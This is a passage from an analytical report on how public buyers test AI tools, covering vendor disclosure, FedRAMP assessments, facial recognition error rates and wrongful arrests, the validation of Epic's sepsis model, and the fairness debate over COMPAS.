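The last row supports starting straight away. With these numbers, testing during use always beats testing first, because the tool's expected benefit in any month (70) exceeds its expected harm (60). But the buyer must be willing to stop after a bad result, which becomes harder once staff have built their routines around the tool. Subtracting harm from benefit also assumes that one person's gain makes up for another's loss, but a patient whom the tool harms during the test gets nothing from the time it saved a doctor.

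This result depends heavily on the assumption that nobody notices when an untested tool fails. If the buyer would notice the failure after D months and stop using the tool, D replaces H on the left side of the formula. When D is less than nine and a half months, testing first is never worthwhile, however long the tool lasts. That case fits a program whose mistakes soon become obvious, but not a score that leaves a struggling student off a list. Another assumption is that the test is perfect. If it caught only half of all failures, the threshold for the 36-month tool would rise from 26% to 45%.

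On the same numbers, each buyer has a reason to wait for another to test the tool. Suppose there are ten identical buyers, each bearing 20% of the harm. One tests first and publishes the result after six months, while the other nine use the tool and stop if the result is bad. The tester loses $138,000 compared with using the tool at once. The others gain an average of $360,000 each, or $3.24 million in total, as long as the result also holds at their sites. A payment of about $16,000 from each of the nine would more than cover the tester's loss, but somebody has to organise it.

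### Asking the vendor

Asking the vendor how well a tool performs is much cheaper than testing it, and in theory the answer should be useful. If vendors can prove how good their products are, the vendor with the best product will publish its results. Buyers will then think less of the vendors that stay silent, which gives the next best a reason to publish, and so on until only the worst stay silent. This reasoning assumes that buyers can check the results and that they think less of vendors that don't publish any.

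Records from the GovAI Coalition, the network of local governments whose model contract terms many cities have borrowed, can help show whether this happens. Its AI FactSheet has 23 open-ended questions for vendors, including how they measure performance and what level they have reached. More than 300 public bodies use it, and the coalition keeps a searchable registry of the answers. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) draws on 39 completed FactSheets and interviews with 19 people, nine from vendors and ten from public bodies. Two of the researchers scored the answers from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (substantial information).

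Vendors were best at describing what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 FactSheets getting the top score. On training data, 22 got the lowest score, with answers such as "tens of thousands of images". Performance results were missing from 21, though 18 of these mentioned some measure of performance without giving a number.

The numbers that vendors did give were hard to use. One reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", which a buyer cannot interpret without knowing what the questions were and who marked the answers. No vendor reported results on a public dataset, so a buyer could not repeat the test or run a competing product on the same cases. Several vendors answered the performance question with business benefits, such as a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time". Time savings matter to buyers too, but they do not show whether the reports are accurate.

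The vendors had reasons for withholding information. Public-records laws let anyone request what a company sends to a government, and one vendor feared that its answers "could get right into your competitor's hands". Another would not describe its methods because "that's our edge". Many vendors also build on a model from a larger company, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, and can't see its training data.

These are good reasons for leaving out prompts, methods and training data, but weaker reasons for leaving out error rates. A company can report that its chatbot correctly answered 80 of 100 typical questions from residents without revealing how the chatbot works, and it can count those answers without knowing how another company trained the underlying model. It might still prefer to keep a poor result from competitors and customers, but buyers need that information. One vendor made a better objection,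 writing that poor results "totally depend on the use case". Buyers may be able to learn how well a tool works for them only by testing it on their own cases.

These vendors also seem to have lost little by staying silent. The coalition mainly checked whether a FactSheet was complete, and left each government to judge the answers. Some vendors treated the form as advertising, and one hoped to "maximize the eyeballs" on it. Public staff did not always want technical detail. A finance specialist in a small city didn't care how a program worked and wanted to know only "how does it solve the problem?" The question is reasonable, but the specialist would need performance results to answer it.

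Kuehnert and colleagues nevertheless defend the FactSheet as a way to begin a conversation. If a vendor says it manages bias through "a mandatory human review process", for example, the buyer can ask what the reviewers do. A privacy specialist at one city described a vendor that answered imperfectly but openly because it felt safe in the relationship and knew the questions were not a "gotcha". The researchers advise governments to follow up vague answers and to tell one another about their experiences with vendors. They also advise the coalition not to certify quality based on FactSheets alone, and recommend adding independent audits, pilots and system tests.

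This defence is convincing for a city that has time to talk and someone who knows what to ask. It is less convincing for an employee who pays for a tool with a government card, or for a city that takes over another government's contract without negotiating. Even a long and friendly conversation may not reveal a tool's error rate if nobody has measured it.

### Assessors whom the vendor pays

An outside assessor could check vendors' claims once for all buyers. The US government has used this arrangement for cloud software security since the early 2010s, through the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP). An outside firm assesses a product, and agencies can then rely on the result without repeating the work. This addresses the problem of the ten buyers, but the vendor chooses and pays the assessor.

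Assessors are often hired by the companies they assess, and may lose a client by failing it. A 2026 ProPublica investigation followed the review of GCC High, Microsoft's cloud services for sensitive government data. A former FedRAMP reviewer said that in 2020 two firms hired by Microsoft, Coalfire and Kratos, privately told the programme they could not get the information they needed for a proper assessment. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to share in confidence any criticism they were unwilling to put in their official reports. People who had worked with the programme said this revealed problems the government might otherwise have missed, but admitted that it undermined the point of having independent assessors. Kratos says it stands by its official assessment. Coalfire did not answer ProPublica's questions.

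Government reviewers at FedRAMP spent years asking Microsoft for diagrams of how one of its products encrypted data moving between servers. Microsoft says it supplied comprehensive documentation, and one of its officials blamed the lack of any standard for the diagrams. In late 2024, an internal report still cited a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP approved the product anyway, with a warning to buyers. Agencies had been free to use it during the review, and the Justice Department had deployed it in 2020. So many agencies depended on it by the time the reviewers decided that the reviewers felt they had little choice but to approve it.

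FedRAMP reviews security, so its approval does not show how often a chatbot is wrong, though agencies may still read too much into it. Kuehnert and colleagues found that local governments already use security certificates as a rough guide to a vendor's quality, partly because no comparable certificate exists for bias or model behaviour. AI companies are now going through FedRAMP too. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) reported in November 2026 that Perplexity had become the first company to complete the programme's new, faster process at a level close to the old "moderate" one. According to ProPublica, FedRAMP has about two dozen employees left and a budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade. GSA, which runs the programme, says that reforms since 2020 have strengthened its oversight.

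One reasonable argument for making vendors pay for assessments is that the price spreads the cost across all of a product's customers, so no single buyer has to fund a test for the rest. The conflict of interest comes mainly from letting the vendor choose the assessor. Vendors could instead pay a fee to a group of buyers, which would pick the assessor, decide what to test and receive the full report.

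## How facial recognition was tested, and how police used it

Unlike most AI tools, facial recognition has a long-standing public test that vendors don't run or score. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, began its programme for comparing face-matching algorithms in 2000. But vendors choose whether to take part, and the test covers only part of what happens in an investigation. Police choose the photograph, the database, the settings and the person who reviews the results, and a mistake in any of these can lead them to an innocent person even when the algorithm is good.

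### From a photograph to a name

A search starts with a probe photo, an image of the person police want to identify, often taken from a security camera. The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) describes three steps that most systems share. The software finds the face in the picture, converts its features into a mathematical representation called a template, and compares that template with the templates of known faces. Each comparison produces a similarity score.

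The software may return either every stored photo that scores above a threshold or a fixed number of the highest-scoring photos. This candidate list can contain dozens or hundreds of faces. Someone then looks through it and picks one candidate or none.

The similarity score measures how close two templates are on a scale that the vendor designed, so a score of 93% doesn't mean there is a 93% chance that the photos show the same person. A system that always returns its 20 best candidates will do so even if the culprit has no photo in the database. In that case, every candidate is wrong, according to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed on behalf of a Florida man whom police wrongly arrested.

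### Why a good 1:1 result says little about a search

Verification, or 1:1 matching, compares a face with one claimed identity, as when a phone checks whether the user is its owner. Identification, or 1:N matching, searches for a face among many. In both, the false match rate is the share of comparisons between two different people's faces that score above the threshold.

Suppose that rate is one in a million. At a passport gate, an impostor carrying someone else's passport would get through once in a million attempts. A police search compares the probe with every photo in the gallery, the set of stored photos, so each search has many chances to go wrong:

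expected false matches ≈ gallery size × false match rate

| Gallery | Photos | False matches per search at 1 in a million | At 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One passport | 1 | 0.000001 | 0.000000001 |
| A medium-sized database | 1 million | 1 | 0.001 |
| Florida's FACES database, 2022 | 38.5 million | 38.5 | 0.04 |
| A large national database | 200 million | 200 | 0.2 |
| Clearview AI, early 2020 | 3 billion | 3,000 | 3 |

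The false match rates are illustrative, not measurements of these systems. The formula assumes that the rate holds on average for the photos in the gallery. Calculating the chance of at least one false match also requires assuming that the comparisons are independent, so that one false match doesn't change the chance of another. The chance is 1 − (1 − f)^N, where f is the false match rate and N is the gallery size. When the expected number of false matches is 1, this chance is about 63%.

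Real comparisons are not independent. A blurred probe image may score fairly high against thousands of faces, and a gallery may contain the suspect's brother. Some searches therefore tend to return many false matches and others none, even if the average is the same.

Most of the candidates a search returns can be wrong even when the algorithm is very good. Suppose the culprit is in a gallery of a million photos half the time, and the system finds him in 90% of those cases but also wrongly matches one photo in a million. Searches then return an average of 0.45 true matches and one false match, so about 31% of candidates are correct. With 38.5 million photos and the same rates, the share falls to about 1%.

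A higher threshold would reduce false matches but miss more true ones. To average only one false match per hundred searches of 200 million photos, the system would need a false match rate of one in 20 billion. A strong 1:1 result is still some evidence of quality, because both tasks use templates, but it doesn't measure how many innocent people a police force's searches will return.

### Clearview AI's tests came later, and it did well

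Clearview AI was offering police free trials by November 2019, and its chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, has cited a 2019 child-abuse investigation by the Department of Homeland Security as one of the company's successes. Clearview's first NIST result came in October 2021 and covered only 1:1 matching. Police used the product for 1:N searching, and NIST published a result for that in November 2021. The validation gap for searching was therefore about two years or more, and all the searches that BuzzFeed News counted took place before NIST published the 1:N result.

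Biometric Update's *Clearview enters NIST biometric accuracy test with a splash amid image struggle* reports that Clearview's matching accuracy in the 1:1 test was above 99% for all demographic groups in the visa, mugshot and border categories. Clearview also had the best score of any American vendor on "wild" photos. Ton-That said the company started with the 1:1 test because NIST had required vendors to pass it before entering the 1:N test, a rule it dropped only in August 2021, and because only the 1:1 test broke results down by race. Clearview also did well in the 1:N test.

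The version of Clearview's algorithm that NIST tested did well, so assuming it was bad because it was untested would have been a mistake. But the police departments that used Clearview in 2019 had no independent way of knowing how good it was. They also weren't necessarily using the version NIST tested, since Ton-That said in 2021 that the company was still "in the process of rolling out" that version. The NIST results therefore don't show how often the earlier searches were wrong.

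### What a laboratory test leaves out

Database photos tend to be good because people face the camera in even light for a driving licence or a mugshot. Probe photos from security cameras are often dark, blurred or taken from an angle. The Congressional Research Service notes that poor lighting and image quality can prevent software from finding usable features. A test can include difficult photos, as NIST's "wild" category does, but its results apply to a police force only if the force's probes are about as good as the photos in the test.

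Image problems can affect some people more than others. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2025 study, sponsored by the Department of Homeland Security, of systems that used older, non-proprietary methods. In certain realistic conditions, these systems detected the faces of 99.7% of lighter-skinned people but only about 76% of darker-skinned people. A 2023 study for the department found that 99% of the 158 systems it tested gave higher similarity scores to lighter-skinned participants.

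Failing to detect a face is a different error from matching it to a stranger's, and may even benefit a suspect. But false match rates also vary between groups. Yu and Wessler, two lawyers at the ACLU, cite several studies that found higher rates for people of colour, women, the young and the elderly. If one group's rate is ten times the average, comparing the probe with photos of that group will produce ten times as many false matches per photo, and a good overall score can hide this.

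The algorithm's test score also doesn't measure how a police force uses it. One force may require a high similarity score before it investigates anybody, while another accepts the best candidate whatever the score. Human reviewers also make mistakes. The training materials for FACES, the Florida database, leave the decision about a match to the user, but according to the ACLU's complaint they set no numerical standard for image quality and no procedure for deciding. In 2024 the US Commission on Civil Rights recommended that NIST write a protocol for testing systems in operation and that deployed systems undergo such tests twice a year.

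### How a search led to an arrest in Florida

Robert Dillon, a commercial crabber from Fort Myers, is suing police over an arrest that shows how these weaknesses can combine. The account below is his side of the case, taken from his complaint.

In November 2023, a man tried to persuade a young girl to leave a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach with him. An officer used his phone to photograph the security footage on a computer screen. The suspect's face was partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. The lead investigator, Scott O'Connell, sent images to neighbouring agencies. The complaint alleges that he sent the phone photos, although police had access to the video.

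A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran a search and reported that Dillon was "a 93% match on facial features". The sergeant allegedly didn't mention the number of other candidates the search had returned or their scores. O'Connell phoned Dillon, who said that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had a scar from his hairline to his nose. O'Connell replied that he was convinced it was Dillon.

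The restaurant's manager had described the suspect as a regular customer, but Dillon lived more than 300 miles away. The manager had been working that night but hadn't followed the man's conversation with the girl. She picked Dillon's photograph from a set of six. Two days later, a search of licence-plate cameras found neither of his vehicles in the county around the date of the incident. The warrant application included the 93% figure and the manager's choice, but left out the plate search, the phone call and the manager's description of the suspect as a regular. Police arrested Dillon in August 2024, and prosecutors later dropped the charges.

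Jacksonville Beach police had a written policy that described search results as "strictly investigative leads". It did not specify what evidence an officer needed before seeking a warrant or what the officer had to tell the judge. According to the complaint, O'Connell could have asked McDonald's for mobile-order records, since the man had apparently ordered online, or looked for clearer footage of his earlier visits. Either might have led to the real suspect, even after a false match.

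### The documented wrongful arrests

By June 2026 the ACLU knew of 15 people in the United States whom police had wrongly arrested after relying on facial recognition, according to its *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Due to False Facial Recognition* (2026). ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) describes another such case, in which police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank.

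The table lists all 16 cases. Most details come from the ACLU or the plaintiffs' court filings. Entries that give only "independent corroboration" are based on the ACLU's general description of the cases.

| Person | Police force and date of arrest | What police skipped or overlooked |
|---|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks | Woodbridge, New Jersey, February 2019 | Pending DNA and fingerprint results |
| Michael Oliver | Detroit, July 2019 | Tattoos covering his arms |
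| Robert Williams | Detroit, January 2020 | Evidence beyond a photo lineup |
| Kimberlee Williams | Maryland forces, June 2021 | Whether she had been in Maryland; the name on a fraudulent cheque |
| Christopher Gatlin | St. Louis, August 2021 | Independent corroboration |
| Alonzo Sawyer | Maryland transit police, March 2022 | Evidence beyond an officer's visual comparison |
| Randal Quran Reid | Georgia, on a Louisiana warrant, November 2022 | Whether he had been in Louisiana |
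| Porcha Woodruff | Detroit, February 2023 | Her pregnancy, at eight months |
| Jason Killinger | Reno, September 2023 | Independent corroboration of a casino's match |
| Robert Dillon | Jacksonville Beach, August 2024 | His scar, the distance and the plate search |
| Alain Vizcay Osorio | Florence, Kentucky, 2024 | Whether he had been at the bank |
| Javier Lorenzano-Nunez | Phoenix, October 2024 | Independent corroboration |
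| Trevis Williams | New York, April 2025 | A difference of 8 inches in height and 70 pounds in weight |
| Angela Lipps | Tennessee, on a Fargo warrant, July 2025 | Her build and tattoos; whether she had been in North Dakota |
| Beau Burgess | Orlando, August 2025 | Independent corroboration |
| Jalil Richardson | Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, case reported June 2026 | Evidence beyond a photo lineup |

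Many of the missing checks were ordinary police work and required no knowledge of AI. Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma, spent six months in jail over bank withdrawals in Maryland. Yu and Wessler write that her social media posts from the period were tagged with locations in Oklahoma. Lipps was in custody from July until Christmas Eve, and prosecutors dropped the charges after seeing bank records that placed her in Tennessee. ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) notes that part of her detention also involved alleged probation violations in an unrelated case.

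In at least four of the cases, the force that sought or made the arrest hadn't run the search. The sheriff's office ran it for Jacksonville Beach police, and an investigator in West Fargo produced the lead in Lipps's case. Killinger was arrested after a match by the Peppermill casino (Burt, 2026, *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance on third-party LFR*). In Kimberlee Williams's case, a bank investigator sent the image to an email list and someone on the list ran it through a facial recognition system, but the investigator did not tell police which one. A department can receive a match this way without buying facial recognition, so a rule requiring buyers to test their tools wouldn't cover that department.

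Police in more than half of the ACLU's 15 cases sought confirmation by showing a witness a photo lineup. The facial recognition search undermines the lineup as independent evidence because the software picks someone who resembles the culprit. Police then add photographs of other people who resemble that candidate but probably look less like the culprit. A witness with an accurate memory may therefore choose the candidate even if he is innocent. Detroit and Indiana now bar police from arresting someone based only on a facial recognition lead and a photo lineup.

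Judges have disagreed about how much checking the law requires. In August 2025 a federal judge dismissed Woodruff's suit against a Detroit officer (Insurance Journal, 2025). The robbery victim had picked Woodruff from a lineup, and the judge said the officer had not been immediately aware of evidence that would have cleared her. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky let Osorio's suit proceed, writing that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The detective denies wrongdoing. The two rulings suggest a lineup can help protect an officer in court, even though it adds little evidence when software selected the suspect.

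### Why the arrests do not give an error rate

Sixteen known mistakes are few compared with the number of searches police have run. Police also arrest innocent people without using facial recognition, often because a witness picks the wrong person. A supporter could reasonably argue that the technology makes fewer mistakes than the methods it replaces, and the list of arrests isn't enough to disprove that.

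The list of known cases can't support the argument either, because nobody knows how complete it is. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026) counted at least nine cases by March 2026, and the ACLU counted 14 in April. Kimberlee Williams's arrest took almost five years to become public, and Gatlin's took more than three. Many defendants may never learn that a search was involved. According to a Washington Post investigation summarised by the AI Incident Database, Miami police ran 2,500 searches between 2020 and 2024, which led to at least 186 arrests and 50 convictions, but fewer than 7% of defendants were told about the technology.

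The other 136 arrests weren't necessarily mistakes, since prosecutors drop cases for many reasons. To calculate an error rate, a police force would have to record every search, including those that produced no useful match, and later find out whether each lead was right. Without such records, a force could use facial recognition for years and learn about its errors mainly from lawsuits.

### Federal agencies did not know what their staff used

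Some federal agencies had no list of the systems their employees used. GAO's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2021) surveyed 42 agencies that employ law enforcement officers and found that 20 owned or used facial recognition. Fourteen used it in criminal investigations, and all 14 relied at least partly on systems owned by states, companies or other outside bodies. Only one of the 14 agencies knew which outside systems its employees were using.

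The auditors made the same two recommendations to each of the other 13 agencies, which were to track the use of outside systems and then assess their risks, including the risk of inaccurate results. Agencies had carried out 17 of the 26 recommendations by March 2026. GAO closed another four because the agencies had stopped using such systems or had no plans to use them. The other five were still open.

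Two of those five concern the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives, and two concern the Drug Enforcement Administration. Both agencies say they are waiting for the Justice Department to finalize a policy that it has put on hold. The fifth concerns the State Department's Bureau of Diplomatic Security, which now has a review procedure but has not satisfied GAO that it assesses the risks of the systems it uses. The FBI completed its assessments but did not give them to GAO until June 2025, more than five years after the period of use the auditors examined.

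Training also came late. GAO's *Facial Recognition Services* (2023) covered seven agencies in the Justice and Homeland Security departments that used commercial or non-profit search services between October 2019 and March 2022. None of them required training at first. The six agencies with usable records ran about 60,000 searches before any training requirement was in place. Only 10 of the 196 FBI employees with access to one service had completed facial recognition training.

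The FBI introduced a training requirement in December 2023, and Customs and Border Protection let its two services expire. Seven of that report's ten recommendations are now closed, and the other three concern privacy requirements. GAO listed the two for the Justice Department as open in January 2026 and last updated the one for Homeland Security in June 2025. Privacy reviews and training are useful, but an agency could complete both without measuring how often its searches return the wrong person.

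### Mobile Fortify

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) began using a phone app called Mobile Fortify on 20 May 2025. An agent photographs someone's face, or captures their fingerprints or identity document. The app sends the data to Customs and Border Protection (CBP), whose systems look for matches and return names and other personal details. CBP uses technology from NEC, a Japanese company.

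The Department of Homeland Security's 2025 *AI Use Case Inventory* classes the app as "deployed" and "high-impact". The ICE entry lists testing before deployment as in progress, along with the impact assessment, an independent review, operator training, monitoring and an appeal process. The app did have an authorisation to operate, which is mainly a security approval. When the department published the inventory in late January 2026, agents had been using the app for more than eight months.

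The department says the app helps officers confirm identities in the field faster and more efficiently. According to the inventory, ICE did not test the matching models because CBP owns and operates them. The department did not respond to FedScoop's request for comment before the outlet published *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026).

CBP owns the models, but ICE uses them for a different task. The Congressional Research Service says that ICE's facial images go to the Traveler Verification Service, which CBP also uses at airports. At an airport, the service can compare a traveller with photos of the people expected there that day. With 20,000 expected travellers and a false match rate of one in a million, it would produce one false match in 50 searches. A photo taken on the street may be worse than one taken at an airport, and the person in it could be anyone. The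 Congressional Research Service also describes Mobile Fortify as a 1:N search, although "confirming" an identity sounds like a 1:1 check.

The Congressional Research Service says ICE's face scans may contribute to the detention of people the system misidentifies. ICE does not have to let people opt out, and it keeps each photo for 15 years. It can also scan US citizens, and a lawsuit in Minnesota alleges that ICE detained a citizen after agents repeatedly tried to scan his face.

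FedScoop reported that federal rules required agencies to stop using high-impact tools by April 2026 if the tools still lacked the minimum safeguards. In June, internal documents showed that ICE planned to give potentially more than a thousand agencies a facial recognition app for checking immigration status, according to *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026). Raw Story's *Unearthed docs show ICE plans to arm police with 'flawed' facial recognition* (2026) put the number at over 1,200 local police departments in 32 states and identified the app as the ICE Task Force Module, which searches a database of 250 million entries. Some local police already had access, according to *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026).

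If one comparison in a million produced a false match, a search of that database would return about 250 wrong candidates. The real rate may be far lower, but it would have to be about one in 25 billion to average one false match per hundred searches. In July 2026 the department also faced a Privacy Act lawsuit over its Automated Targeting System, including the system's facial recognition. The privacy organisation EPIC (2026) published the complaint.

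## How risk scores performed at sites that had not tested them

Unlike police who bought face-matching software, buyers of risk scores have rarely been able to look up results from a public test. They usually had the vendor's accuracy figure, which came from other organisations' cases. Several scores did much worse when someone later checked them at the sites that used them.

### A sepsis score at Michigan

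Epic Systems supplies many US hospitals with electronic health records software and prediction models that run inside the records software. One model rates each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 and updates the rating every 15 minutes. Epic built the first version on data from three health organisations and released it in 2018. By 2021, 170 customers representing hundreds of hospitals were using it.

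That year a team at the University of Michigan published what it described as the first independent validation. The researchers reviewed 38,455 adult stays at Michigan Medicine, the university's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. They compared the model's scores with whether each patient later met clinical criteria for sepsis, which happened in 2,552 stays (7%). The AUC was 0.63. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 in its documentation, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

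Michigan's threshold for an alert was a score of 6. At that setting the model flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843 involved sepsis, and missed the other 1,709 cases. Its sensitivity was therefore 33% and its specificity 83%. Bayes' rule gives the positive predictive value:

PPV = (0.33 × 0.066) / (0.33 × 0.066 + 0.17 × 0.934) ≈ 0.12

Staff would have had to open about eight charts for every true case. This ratio overstates the model's usefulness, because doctors had already begun treating most of the 843 patients it correctly flagged. Only 183 of them had not received timely antibiotics, so the model flagged 38 patients for each one whose treatment an alert might have sped up.

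### Why Epic's figure did not hold

Part of the difference comes from how sepsis is defined. No single test confirms it, so a developer has to choose recorded data to stand in for the condition. Epic used billing codes. A member of the research team said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that billing codes alone were an imprecise definition of sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the study's leaders, said in Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model* that "people bill differently across services and hospitals". A model trained on billing codes from three organisations may therefore not suit a hospital that bills differently.

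Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran a later version of the model on 198,494 visits to Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts and compared its scores with three standard definitions of sepsis. Depending on the definition, the same visits included between 2,366 and 5,832 cases of sepsis, and the AUC for the same scores ranged from 0.85 to 0.94.

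The first version of the model used antibiotic orders as an input. When a doctor who suspects sepsis orders antibiotics, the score rises, and the model appears to have predicted something the doctor already suspected. Researchers call this label leakage. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested for it in 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan by changing which scores were counted.

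| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before doctors ordered any test or treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model's predictions were no better than guessing before doctors acted. Cutting off the data earlier also leaves the model with less information about each patient, so leakage may not explain the whole drop. But a warning is most useful before the doctor has noticed anything, and the median warning time at two county emergency departments was zero minutes.

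The mix of patients also affects the result. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists the first version's results at nine hospitals in one network. The AUC was 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals where about 12% of patients developed sepsis, and 0.72 at the two with the lowest sepsis rates, 4.0% and 4.8%. The AUC does not depend directly on how common a condition is, but a hospital with a lot of sepsis probably also has many other very sick patients, who are harder to tell apart from the septic ones. At Mass General Brigham, the AUC under one definition was 0.89 for all visits but 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department. It was higher for all visits because they included 135,163 emergency visits by people who went home without being admitted, which made the full sample easier.

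Outside studies sometimes match a vendor's figure. Patel and colleagues pooled the outside studies of several Epic models and found that Epic's general deterioration score averaged 0.79, almost exactly what Epic had reported. The first sepsis model averaged 0.65, and a score that predicts death within a longer period averaged 0.76, compared with the 0.89 Epic had reported.

### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the Michigan findings. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company called the researchers' configuration hypothetical and said hospitals needed to tune the model before using it. Epic said the threshold was low and would suit a rapid response team that wanted to assess many patients, while a higher threshold would give ward doctors and nurses fewer false alarms.

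This reply's argument about the threshold is weak. Kamran and colleagues report that Michigan's operations committee had chosen a threshold of 6, which was within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended. The model was already missing two-thirds of cases, and raising the threshold would have made it miss more without changing the AUC.

The 183 patients whom the model might have helped gave Epic a better argument. Because sepsis can be fatal, a hospital could reasonably decide that treating one patient earlier is worth 38 chart reviews. Epic also cited research on about 11,500 patients that associated its system with a 4% reduction in deaths among people with sepsis, according to Healthcare Innovation. Other improvements in care might explain that result, but the research measured survival, which the Michigan study did not.

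### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. It uses a more flexible type of model, is trained on clinical criteria instead of billing codes, and lets a hospital retrain it on data from its own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still ran the old one.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, February 2026) reports the first test of the model at several health systems. The test covered 227,091 visits at four systems, all of which had tuned the model locally. One system had been using the model since August 2023, about two and a half years before the paper came out, although a smaller study of emergency patients had appeared in 2025. The researchers set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of the cases it could score.

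| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis rate among scored visits | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold needed to catch 60% | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases without a usable early score | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site, and Epic's AUC range for it, 0.83 to 0.86, was close to the measured results. Results still differed enough between sites to mislead a buyer. MetroHealth had a higher AUC than Oregon but a lower positive predictive value, because far fewer of its patients had sepsis. A hospital like Michigan that copied Emory's threshold of 37 would catch well under 60% of its sepsis cases.

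The last row reflects how quickly each hospital takes blood. Epic advises ignoring scores from the first hour if there is no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. Counting those patients as missed lowers the model's sensitivity at Michigan from 60% to about 42%.

How researchers count alerts can also make the model look better than it seems to staff. Researchers usually give each patient one result, based on the highest relevant score. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, did this for 31,951 stays in the Tufts Medicine system and got an AUC of 0.86, with six false alerts for each true one. When they judged the scores hour by hour, by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for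 each true one. Tufts used the version without local tuning. At the four systems that had tuned theirs, Wong and colleagues found a smaller drop, to an AUC between 0.75 and 0.86, using a four-hour window.

### Which hospitals test their models

Tufts and Mass General Brigham both collected their results in silent trials. US hospitals reported on their local testing in a 2024 national survey. Of those that used predictive models, 82% said they had evaluated at least some of them for accuracy on their own or their health system's data, and 74% said they had done so for bias. The table shows the share that said they had evaluated all or most of their models.

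| Type of hospital | Accuracy | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% |
| Urban | 75% | 61% |
| Rural | 60% | 50% |
| Government-owned | 53% | 43% |
| Customer of the leading records vendor | 80% | 64% |
| Customer of another records vendor | 52% | 45% |

Hospitals in larger systems are more likely than independent hospitals to evaluate most of their models for accuracy, and the gap grew between 2023 and 2024. The share rose from 66% to 76% in systems and fell from 44% to 41% among independent hospitals. Small hospitals have fewer analysts and may see too few cases to test a model precisely. Even a hospital in a system may not have tested its models on its own patients, because it can report an evaluation that used the whole system's data. In the network of nine hospitals, an average would have hidden the two where the sepsis score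 barely worked.

### COMPAS and the two meanings of a fair score

US courts and probation departments use COMPAS, a set of scores from a company formerly called Northpointe, to estimate how likely someone is to reoffend. New York State began piloting COMPAS in 2001 and had extended it to nearly all its probation departments by 2010, but did not publish a comprehensive evaluation until 2012. In an early outside review, done for California's prison system in 2007, Jennifer Skeem and Jennifer Eno Louden found little evidence that COMPAS measured what it was supposed to.

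New York's evaluation found COMPAS 71% accurate but did not compare racial groups. ProPublica made that comparison in *Machine Bias* (2016), using records of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. The county had adopted COMPAS in 2008, and researchers at Florida State University had tested it there in 2010. ProPublica treated a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would be rearrested within two years.

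| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Share of those not rearrested who had scored medium or high | 45% | 23% |
| Share of those rearrested who had scored low | 28% | 48% |
| Share of those scoring medium or high who were rearrested (PPV) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased because Black defendants who were not rearrested were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to have received a medium or high score. Northpointe replied that Black and white defendants with such scores were rearrested at nearly the same rate. The criminologists Anthony Flores, Kristin Bechtel and Christopher Lowenkamp supported Northpointe in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (2016).

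Both sides' calculations were right. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed how the measures are connected. If p is the share of a group that is rearrested, then

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × sensitivity

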